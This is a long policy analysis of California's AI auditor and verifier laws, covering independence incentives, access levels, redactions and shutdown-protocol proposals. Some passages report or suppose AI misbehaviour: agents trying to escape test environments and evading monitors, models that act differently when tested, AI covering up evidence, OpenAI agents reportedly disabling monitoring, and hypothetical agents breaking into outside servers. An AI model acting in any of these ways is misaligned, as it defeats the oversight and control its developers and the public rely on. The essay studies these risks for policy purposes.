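An earlier version of the bill, analyzed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of finishing its audit. The signed law lets them open salary talks with the company within days of finishing. Federal law is stricter for financial audits. An accounting firm cannot audit a public company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. The difference matters more in AI than in most fields because the audited companies are also the obvious next employers for their auditors.

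The auditor must give its report to the company. The report must describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in access, but neither the auditor nor the company has to publish it or send it to the state.

If someone reports misconduct, the agency may investigate. It may remove an auditor from the registry for a violation and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Removal will be a serious penalty from 2029, when it becomes illegal to sell or conduct covered audits without being on the registry.

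A registered auditor who is a licensed accountant satisfies the independence and reporting rules by following the accounting profession's own standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints. This makes it easy for large accounting firms to enter the market. Their long experience of checking internal controls does not equip them to detect whether a model is hiding what it can do.

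The agency estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors had to cover the lower figure through registration fees, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a small nonprofit might not be able to afford. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the program but does not require them to cover all of it, so the legislature could pay part of the cost from general funds.

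### The dates

In Executive Order N-9-26, Newsom set earlier deadlines for the agency's preparations than either statute does.

| Step | Date in the statute | Date in the executive order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency posts application requirements and criteria for verifiers (SB 813) | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency sets up the auditor registry, fees and complaint system (AB 1405) | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
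| Nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering (AB 1405) | 1 January 2029 | Not changed |
| Agency designates its first verifier | None | None |

The order moves up the agency's deadline but not the date when the ban on unregistered auditors takes effect. If the agency meets its new deadline, auditors will be able to register for 13 months before they have to. The lack of a date for designating the first verifier may matter more, because the agency could post its criteria in May 2027 and still have no verifiers a year later.

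Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that AI labs agreed under an accord with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. That is four months before California has to publish its criteria. By the time the state decides who is qualified, the largest developers will already be used to working with the auditors they chose.

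### What SB 813 lost on the way

SB 813 began in 2025 as a much more ambitious bill. Under the early version, included in CalMatters' bill history, the attorney general would have designated private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have needed a plan to address specified dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. A designated organization could have certified individual models as safe and withdrawn the certificate if a model fell short.

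If somebody sued the developer of a certified model for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had used reasonable care. The presumption was rebuttable, so the plaintiff could still have won by producing strong enough evidence against it.

Certification was voluntary, but many companies would have wanted the legal protection that came with it, which was the bill's main incentive. That protection also made the problem of leniency worse, because developers would have been most attracted to the certifier likeliest to grant it. If a badly certified model harmed someone, the certificate would have made that person's lawsuit harder to win.

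Legislators removed the presumption and later the whole system of certifying models. Under the signed law, a company's audit to a recognized standard is relevant in a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome. A jury can hear about the audit and decide it was a poor one.

The next design put a public commission in charge. As of June 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Two members would have come from businesses that develop or deploy AI, and the others would have included an academic, a worker representative and the attorney general or a designee. The commission would have written a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for systems that go well beyond it. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification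 of AI, sponsored the bill, and several technology trade associations opposed it.

The final amendments removed the commission and its duty to write both standards. The agency now sets criteria for verifiers and consults working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Senate approved the final version 37 to 0, after passing an earlier one 31 to 7. Opposition probably faded because by then the bill certified no models, set no safety standards for them and required nothing of developers.

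### Why a company's own choice of checker is a problem

A developer that picks its verifier can pick a different one next time, and both know this without having to mention it. In October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", Jefferson Public Radio reported. Saurous said this was because auditors want the labs to keep working with them.

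This came from METR, which has previously said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Even an unpaid evaluator can face the pressure, because it needs the company's permission to see unreleased models. Changing who pays would therefore deal with only part of the problem.

A hypothetical verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for three years. If a critical report makes it 50% likely that the developer will switch verifiers, writing one costs the verifier an average of $3 million. If the state caught the verifier hiding the problem, it would revoke the verifier's license, which would cost the verifier $12 million. Hiding the problem is therefore more profitable if the chance of being caught is below 25%. If the developer could not choose its verifier, a critical report would cost the verifier almost nothing, and even a small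 chance of being caught would be enough to deter it from hiding problems.

This can lead a verifier to test a little less thoroughly, accept a weak explanation or word a serious finding mildly, even if it never lies. Such choices are very difficult to prove afterward.

The small size of the market adds to the pressure. A verifier with six equal-sized clients loses a sixth of its business when one leaves, while an accountant with 100 equal-sized clients loses 1%. In November, OpenAI named the four organizations that will assess its safety work, and their tasks barely overlap. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire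 will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

AB 1405's conflict rule is sensible, but Goodfire's role shows how it can further shrink a market that already has few firms. A firm that helps a developer fix its training could not later conduct a covered audit of the same work, because it would be evaluating a system it had helped to build.

A developer that chooses its assessors can usually also decide what they examine. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that researchers complained OpenAI had given its assessors very narrow scopes. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

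Industry groups have argued that AI auditing is too immature to be mandatory. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the field lacked comprehensive standards, a strong framework for professional conduct and enough resources. AB 1405 partly reflects this concern, since it requires auditors to follow recognized standards only where suitable ones exist. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported the bill, replied that people enter new markets once they appear. Both groups are probably right, because a requirement to hire verifiers would bring more of them into the field, but developers would have only a handful to choose from for the first few years.

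### The remedies in the November report

Under the November report's proposals, the state would license verifiers and could revoke the license of one that lacked sufficient independence or technical skill. Verifiers would also have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This requirement would fill the largest gap in SB 813, because the state can hardly judge a verifier without seeing its results.

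A state may be reluctant to revoke a verifier's license when verifiers are scarce, and the verifiers would know that. If only four organizations can assess a frontier model and the law requires every large developer to use one, revoking a license could leave several companies unable to comply. The regulator therefore needs smaller penalties, such as fines, a ban on taking new clients or an order to repeat the work. SB 813 already lets the agency write procedures for suspension, which would partly meet that need.

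The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to verifiers, so that companies no longer choose who evaluates them. This would directly address the soft pressure that Saurous described. Legislators would also have to decide who pays.

In Jefferson Public Radio's account, the state would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Companies would still pay their verifiers directly. A 10% surcharge on a $2 million contract, for example, would raise $200,000 for public computing but leave the verifier just as dependent on its client. It would also add slightly more to the price of a thorough audit than to the price of a quick one. CalCompute might indirectly help independence if outside researchers used it to check verifiers' results, but a charge that went into a common fund to pay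 verifiers would help much more.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) comes closer to such a fund. It objects that AI safety claims still rely on tests run by the companies or by vendors they select, and proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. With such a body, a developer would pay into the system instead of paying its own examiner.

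### What happened when Gujarat changed the rules

Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, had the same problem with pollution audits. The state required its dirtier factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the pollution control board. Auditors needed the board's approval, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomized trial with 473 factories.

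The researchers picked 233 factories at random for the new system and left the others under the old one. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent technicians returned to some factories and repeated the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

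Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were writing down whatever number would pass.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that the auditors already knew how to measure pollution and that the old system gave them the wrong incentives.

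Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest drop given how much pollution varies between factories. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an accurate report.

The clearest lesson for California is that a license does not make an auditor independent. Gujarat's auditors already had official approval, yet most violations went unreported. The trial supports assignment by an outside party only in combination with central payment and repeat measurements. The researchers introduced all three together, so the main result does not show how much random assignment would have achieved alone. The November report discusses assignment as a possibility. If the state adopted it without central payment and systematic rechecking, it would be using an arrangement that the trial did not test.

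Rechecking would be harder with AI. A technician can put a probe in the same chimney a few days later and compare the reading with a fixed legal limit. An AI developer may have changed its model by then, and two competent teams can get different results from the same model because one asks better questions. The state could make rechecking easier by requiring developers to keep a copy of the tested version and verifiers to keep their test materials and records. AB 1405 already requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for ten years. A second team could then repeat a random sample of the tests, though it would find it harder to repeat a judgment about a company's safety culture.

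Random assignment also works best when many auditors can do the same job. With perhaps six large clients and a few specialized verifiers, a verifier that offended a company this year might be assigned to it again next year, or want a job there. The state could still rotate verifiers, assign two to the most important questions and stop a developer from rejecting one without a documented conflict of interest. These rules would remove the developer's easiest way of punishing a critical report, though they would not recreate the conditions in Gujarat.

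Finally, Gujarat had a legal limit on emissions, and its pollution board could penalize or even close a factory that exceeded it. California has no minimum safety standard for frontier models, so an honest verifier could show only that a company had broken its own published promises. Better incentives for verifiers would therefore achieve much less unless the legislature also adopted the proposed standards.

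### Private regulators or state inspectors

Gillian Hadfield, one of the four advisers on the November report, has argued for years that private organizations should do much of this work. Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later cofounded Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators that offer methods for achieving them. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government monitors the regulators' results and withdraws licenses from those that perform badly.

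The argument for private regulators is that legislatures write rules slowly and agencies struggle to pay the salaries that AI specialists can earn elsewhere. Private regulators could hire faster and change their tests every month if necessary. Competing for clients would give them a reason to find cheaper and better methods, while elected officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable. SB 813 as signed contains only a small piece of this system, the official recognition of private experts. The November proposals would add mandatory use, state standards and revocable licenses.

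Competition is also the weak point, because developers may choose the private regulator least likely to find danger instead of the one best at finding it at a reasonable price. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring results. That could work for delivery drones, their example, because an official can count the crashes. But a verifier responsible for preventing catastrophes could do careless work for ten years without a disaster, and after the first one it would be too late to learn that the government should have revoked its license. For catastrophic risk, the government would have to judge the quality of the testing itself, so it would need many of the experts the scheme was meant to let it do without.

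A state inspectorate would have no commercial relationship with the developers it inspected. Its staff would keep their salaries even if a developer disliked a report, and they could compare what they saw at rival companies. A 2026 ballot proposal would have created a similar body. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which estimates the cost of initiatives for voters, described a California AI Safety Commission that would be independent of other state bodies and have authority to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined as companies of a certain size that did substantial AI research and development in the state. This commission was separate from the similarly named one that legislators removed from SB 813.

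The initiative does not appear to have become law. Two weeks after the November election, the Governor of California was still recommending mandatory state oversight of these companies, which would make little sense if voters had just approved a commission to carry it out. It is less clear whether voters rejected the proposal or it never reached the ballot.

Public inspectors can also be too few or too inexperienced, and a governor who wants to attract investment can pressure them. They may also hope to work for the companies they inspect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee treated the state's limited expertise as a reason to find good private auditors, and an inspectorate would need far more expertise than a registry does.

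In another study in Gujarat, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections at some factories and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. Inspections that the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, because officials had a good idea of where to look. This suggests that an AI inspectorate would benefit more from knowledgeable staff who are free to follow their suspicions than from many routine visits.

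California could combine private and public testing. Private verifiers could run most of the tests, since they employ most of the people with the necessary expertise, while the state assigned them and paid them from a levy on developers. A small public team could repeat some of the tests and investigate when the results differed. This team might need a few dozen specialists, far fewer than a full inspectorate would, and it would give the state a way to identify a bad verifier before a disaster happened.

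## What verifiers may see and what their tests can establish

Even an honest and well-paid verifier can report only on what a developer lets it examine. No California law yet requires a developer to hire a verifier or give one access. The outsiders who now work inside AI companies are there by agreement.

### One verification from start to finish

The November report would put verifiers' access into law. According to UA.News, licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and have sufficient access to the developers' models. The Governor of California says testing would run through training, development and deployment, so it would begin long before the public could use a model.

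Suppose the state adopts a standard under which a developer's monitoring must catch at least 95% of an agent's attempts to leave its test environment. The verifier has to design a test for this. It might stage 200 escape attempts, some crude and some disguised as ordinary work, and count an attempt as caught only if an alert reaches a person within ten minutes. To disguise the attempts well, the verifier needs to read the monitoring software and talk to the engineers who maintain it. It also needs access to the model, because attempts the model generates are more realistic than ones a person writes.

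If the monitoring catches 170 of the 200 attempts, the rate is 85% and the developer fails. The verifier sends the state a full report, including how the other 30 attempts got through. It can't safely publish the full report, since describing those 30 attempts would show people how to evade the monitoring. For the public version, the legislature could borrow SB 53's rule that companies must describe what they redact. The public would then learn the standard, the 85% result and that some details are missing. When the developer retrains the model or changes the monitoring, the verifier runs the test again.

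A staff member at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. In October it published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Both exercises found new weaknesses, but neither company could pass or fail because no state standard defined how many weaknesses were too many.

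In September, the Governor of California asked in the executive order about verifying companies' filings under standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". A verifier would then have judged both the developer and the standard, and a developer free to choose its verifier could have looked for one that accepted a lenient standard. Under the November report, the state sets the standard and the verifier decides only how to test whether developers meet it. The verifier would still have a good deal of discretion. For example, it could choose how sophisticated to make the 200 escape attempts in a test, and crude attempts are much easier to catch than clever ones.

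### Verifiers inside the labs

The order also included a question about stationing verifiers on site for periodic audits. According to UA.News, the report calls for ongoing assessment and sufficient access; UA.News mentions no requirement to give verifiers an office. The agency seems to have asked for more frequent scrutiny than the order described but left open where verifiers would work.

A verifier working on site can hear about a problem while engineers are still debating it, whereas a visitor may read about it months later in a document prepared for visitors. The developer also doesn't have to send unreleased model weights to anyone else's computers. However, it is harder to write a damning report about people one knows well. Verifiers could reduce this risk by rotating their staff, if they have enough people.

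### What each level of access can confirm

| Access | What the outsider gets | What the outsider can confirm | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | The same product as any customer | Whether people can get the released model to do harm despite its safeguards | What the model can do without safeguards, and anything about unreleased models |
| Model without safeguards | A version that does not refuse dangerous requests | What the model is capable of | Whether the company's safeguards and monitoring work |
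| Internal documents | Private risk assessments, test results, written answers and interviews | Whether public statements match the company's own evidence | Whatever the company did not write down or hand over |
| Employee-like access | Company hardware, office space and internal systems | How the company behaves from day to day, and whether it handed over the important documents | Whatever the company excludes, or does not know itself |

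Outsiders are not guaranteed even the lowest level of access. California's 2025 report warned that companies discourage safety research "by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers", as quoted in Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot misbehave may break its terms of service and lose their account. The report favored a safe harbor for people who do such testing in good faith.

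To learn how much harm a thief could do with a stolen model, a verifier has to test the model without safeguards. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen may still have all the relevant knowledge in its weights, and a thief who stole the weights could train the refusals away.

Internal documents and interviews let an evaluator compare what a company publishes with what it knows. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. But in such reviews the company selects the materials, and the evaluator can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists. Employee-like access mostly solves that problem, because the evaluator can search the company's internal materials itself.

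### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the design of the network). Withholding the architecture could matter for safety, because some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read.

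Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question the redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow topics and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. An approval requirement weakens an evaluation considerably, because the public can't tell whether an evaluator found nothing or wasn't allowed to report what it found. Reuters reported that same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what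 outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic had since become more flexible.

Security professionals disagreed about how much Anthropic's six independent evaluators could accomplish. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had likened the evaluators to the examiners regulators station in large banks, and Krell pointed out that banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

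Krell is probably right that a team of six will leave much of the company unexamined, but METR's reviews that autumn show how much a few people can learn from private evidence. The new arrangement seems to have contributed little to those reviews, since Anthropic announced it only days or weeks before METR published them.

On 20 October, METR published its review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. On 5 November, it published a review of the part on automated research and a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

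Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

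METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

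Verifying a company's filings in California would involve something close to this. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An understatement does not necessarily break that rule, and METR did not accuse Anthropic of breaking the law. But the state can hardly consider whether an understatement breaks the rule unless someone has read both versions.

### OpenAI's assessors and the White House accord

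OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in November, ties access to particular projects. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may see model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible, according to ITPro. Apollo will look for covert misbehavior in selected models, some of them unreleased, and check whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect it. For that check, Apollo gets records of suspicious behavior that OpenAI flagged and of what the company did about it, which outside testing could not replace. Because access is limited by project, an assessor that finds something worrying outside its assignment may have no right to pursue it.

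Both companies present these arrangements partly as a way to honor the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Under the one-page accord, companies are to have internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive reports and make sure problems get fixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that it contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

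Stan lists the dates the signatories agreed on in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, by which date the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to audit against, and the companies have set no date for finishing the audits.

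Under the accord, the companies meet regularly to set their own standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document establishes no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that no one can compare. California's proposal would have the state write the standards and receive the full results. Still, the accord has probably gotten some outsiders into the labs more than a year before any California requirement could take effect by default. It also says that turning its steps into laws or regulations may make sense, so the signatories would find it awkward to argue that independent audits are wrong in principle.

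### Why a good result proves less than a bad one

A verifier that gets a model to break into a well-defended network has proved that the model can do so. If the attempt fails, the model may lack the ability, or the verifier may have given it poor instructions or too few tools, or stopped too early. More effort can turn a negative result into a positive one but will rarely undo a positive result.

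In 2025, several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts. A state standard would need a rule for inconclusive tests, because a standard that required extra safeguards only when danger was proven would have allowed these models to be released without them.

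Rare failures are also hard to exclude. Suppose that an agent breaks out of its limits once in every 1,000 tasks, and that a verifier watches it perform 3,000 tasks. The chance of seeing no failure at all is:

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the verifier can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the developer's agents perform a million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 1,000 failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. A verifier would need the developer's own chips to run that many on an unreleased model, so the developer would influence how thorough the test could be. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) similarly complains that private companies control most of the data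 and computing power that third-party auditing requires.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The International AI Safety Report found that some models can distinguish between the two and change their behavior accordingly. For such a model, 3 million clean tests might show only that it behaves well when it detects a test. Verifiers can partly get around this by studying records of the model's real work inside the company, which is one of the better arguments for giving them employee-like access. But METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their misbehavior, and OpenAI's agents have already disabled monitoring. Before relying on the records, a careful verifier would therefore check that an agent can't alter them.

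Results also go out of date. METR's 5 November verdict that the risk had been low concerned the models Anthropic had in mid-July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, at least two of them after July. At this pace, an annual audit, such as Illinois will require, could miss several models in a row.

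Testing each model just before release would not be enough, because companies use their models internally first, and one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. The November report's plan to assess models during training and development addresses this problem. To keep the work manageable, verifiers could run a short set of tests at each significant change and a full assessment when those tests show a jump in ability.

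### The argument over redaction

In the assessment behind its speed estimate, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic could redact anything not already public, whereas the redactions it announced for the embedded team are narrowly defined. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

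Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

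The argument about a road map is serious, and safety advocates who want slower progress should find it more persuasive than most people do. But it is also convenient for a company that was preparing to go public, and readers cannot tell how many of the redactions it covers. Knowing what drives the speedup also matters for judging the risk. If the speedup comes mostly from AI doing the research, as METR believes, it may reinforce itself in a way that a speedup from hiring more people would not.

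The November proposal would make this dispute much less important by giving the state the unredacted findings. A rival's interest in Anthropic's methods is a reason to keep them from the public, but not from a regulator that keeps them confidential. But the regulator would then hold sensitive information about every large developer, which would make it an obvious target for spies and thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a credential for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The state could lower the risk by having its staff read the most sensitive passages at the developer's offices instead of keeping copies.

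The public would still have to take some conclusions on trust. AB 1405 already requires auditors to describe material gaps in their access, and the legislature could also require them to list every redaction that affected a conclusion, as METR did in its table. The legislature could also let the regulator overrule redactions, so that the company under review would no longer make the final decision about what the public may read.

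## What a shutdown requirement obliges a developer to build

To test a shutdown capability, a verifier needs a definition of what has to stop. Legislators and officials in Sacramento and Washington have written several since 2024, but none is in force. The definitions differ on what must stop, how fast, who decides and what proof the company must give.

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an engineer at a large AI company discovers that 300 of its coding agents have broken into an outside firm's servers and are copying files. The agents were doing routine programming for the company, not taking part in a test. They run on the same model that millions of customers use. The attack has hurt nobody, and the damage so far is small.

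### SB 1047's "full shutdown"

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself if the developer controlled it, and every derivative the developer controlled. A covered model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. The developer would have had to build the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began.

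Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with limited fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. An agent is a model combined with other software, so the 300 coding agents would probably have counted as derivatives. A customer that put more than $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations into fine-tuning would have created a new covered model and become responsible for shutting it down.

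Amendments narrowed the definition. *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges* (Lacourt, 2024) summarized the bill that summer with the words "controlled by a developer" applying to derivatives but not to the original model. Under that wording, a company that had published its weights might have had to stop copies on strangers' computers, which it had no means of doing. The final text applied the condition to the original model as well. But it did not define control, and a developer whose model ran on a cloud company's chips could have argued about what the word meant.

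A full shutdown meant stopping everything on the list, which on that Saturday morning would have cut off millions of customers to deal with 300 agents. The company could have stopped only the agents, and any sensible company would have tried that first. But SB 1047 did not specifically require the company to build that smaller control. The bill imposed only a general duty to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against critical harm.

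The bill required each developer to set its own conditions for a shutdown, describe them in its safety protocol in enough detail for others to tell whether it had followed them, and carry out the protocol as written. A company that had promised to shut down whenever its agents attacked an outsider would have had to do so. A company that had reserved shutdown for the bill's "critical harms", which meant mass casualties, $500 million in damage or something comparably grave, could have kept the model running after a less serious attack. Developers therefore had an incentive to promise less, as they do when writing their frameworks under SB 53.

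Developers also had to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as hospitals or the power grid, though they did not have to avoid disruption. To weigh that risk in an emergency, a developer would need to know already which customers depend on the model and what they use it for. In practice the clause would have pushed developers to keep a list of those customers, and perhaps to build a way of cutting them off last.

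The word "promptly" could have caused the most trouble. Suppose the engineer calls a manager, the manager wakes the executives, and at 8 a.m. they decide to stop the agents, which takes five minutes. If each of the 300 agents takes one action every ten seconds, they take 9,000 actions in those five minutes and about 657,000 counting from the discovery, six hours before the decision. SB 1047 required a capability to *enact* a shutdown promptly, which suggests that the delay was measured from the decision. On that reading the company would have complied, even though nearly all of the damage happened before the executives decided.

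SB 1047 also placed duties on operators of computing clusters, which it defined as sets of closely networked machines that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second and be used to train AI. At that speed, a cluster would need about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down the machines the customer was using to train or run models, which would have provided a second way to stop a model if its developer could not or would not act.

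As proof of compliance, the developer would have sent the attorney general a statement and undergone the yearly audit. An auditor could have checked that a shutdown system existed, but the bill's shutdown clause did not require a shutdown drill.

Wiener's next bill required much less. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed making developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control, but stressed that they would not have to keep that ability. The signed law requires developers to explain how they respond to critical safety incidents, but not to have a way to shut a model down.

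### The risk containment protocol

The November 2026 report would bring the duty back in a different form. Companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols to shut down their models if needed", according to the governor's announcement in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The protocols would cover four levels: computing power, agents, access inside the company, and deployment to customers.

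A single switch would shut down too much in some emergencies and be useless in others. Cutting off customers would not stop the 300 agents, which work for the company itself. Stopping every copy of the model would stop the agents, but it might also stop the programs that monitor them, since a company may well use its own model for monitoring. Executives also hesitate to use a control that shuts down their whole business, and the agents keep working during the delay.

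With four levels of shutdown, the engineer could start by pausing the 300 agents and canceling their passwords. If other agents were behaving the same way, the company could block its own staff and programs from starting new ones. It would restrict customers' access only if the fault might affect them too, and would withdraw computing power if the other measures failed.

CalMatters reported that developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. Continuing checks by a verifier, which Newsom asked about in September, would be stronger proof than SB 1047's yearly audit. Companies change their software constantly, so a control that worked in January may not work on the agents they add in March.

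The state would still need to make the protocol specific enough for a verifier to pass or fail it. It could set a time limit for each level, perhaps five minutes to pause all of a company's agents and an hour to withdraw a model from customers. The longer limit would give hospitals time to switch to something else. The protocol should also name who can act. The engineer on duty ought to be able to pause the agents without asking anyone, but it is reasonable to have someone senior decide whether to cut off every customer. Without such a rule, a verifier could confirm that the controls work in five minutes but miss that getting permission to use them takes six hours.

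### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal version in July 2026. In late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It would cover a company only if the company offers such a system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. This revenue test is narrower than the one in SB 53, which counts all of a company's revenue. But the lawyer Nikki Bhargava pointed out in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that the federal bill is broader in another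 respect, because it reaches companies that operate systems built on somebody else's frontier model.

Within 90 days of the act becoming law, the secretary of homeland security would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop the system from running;
- end all users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

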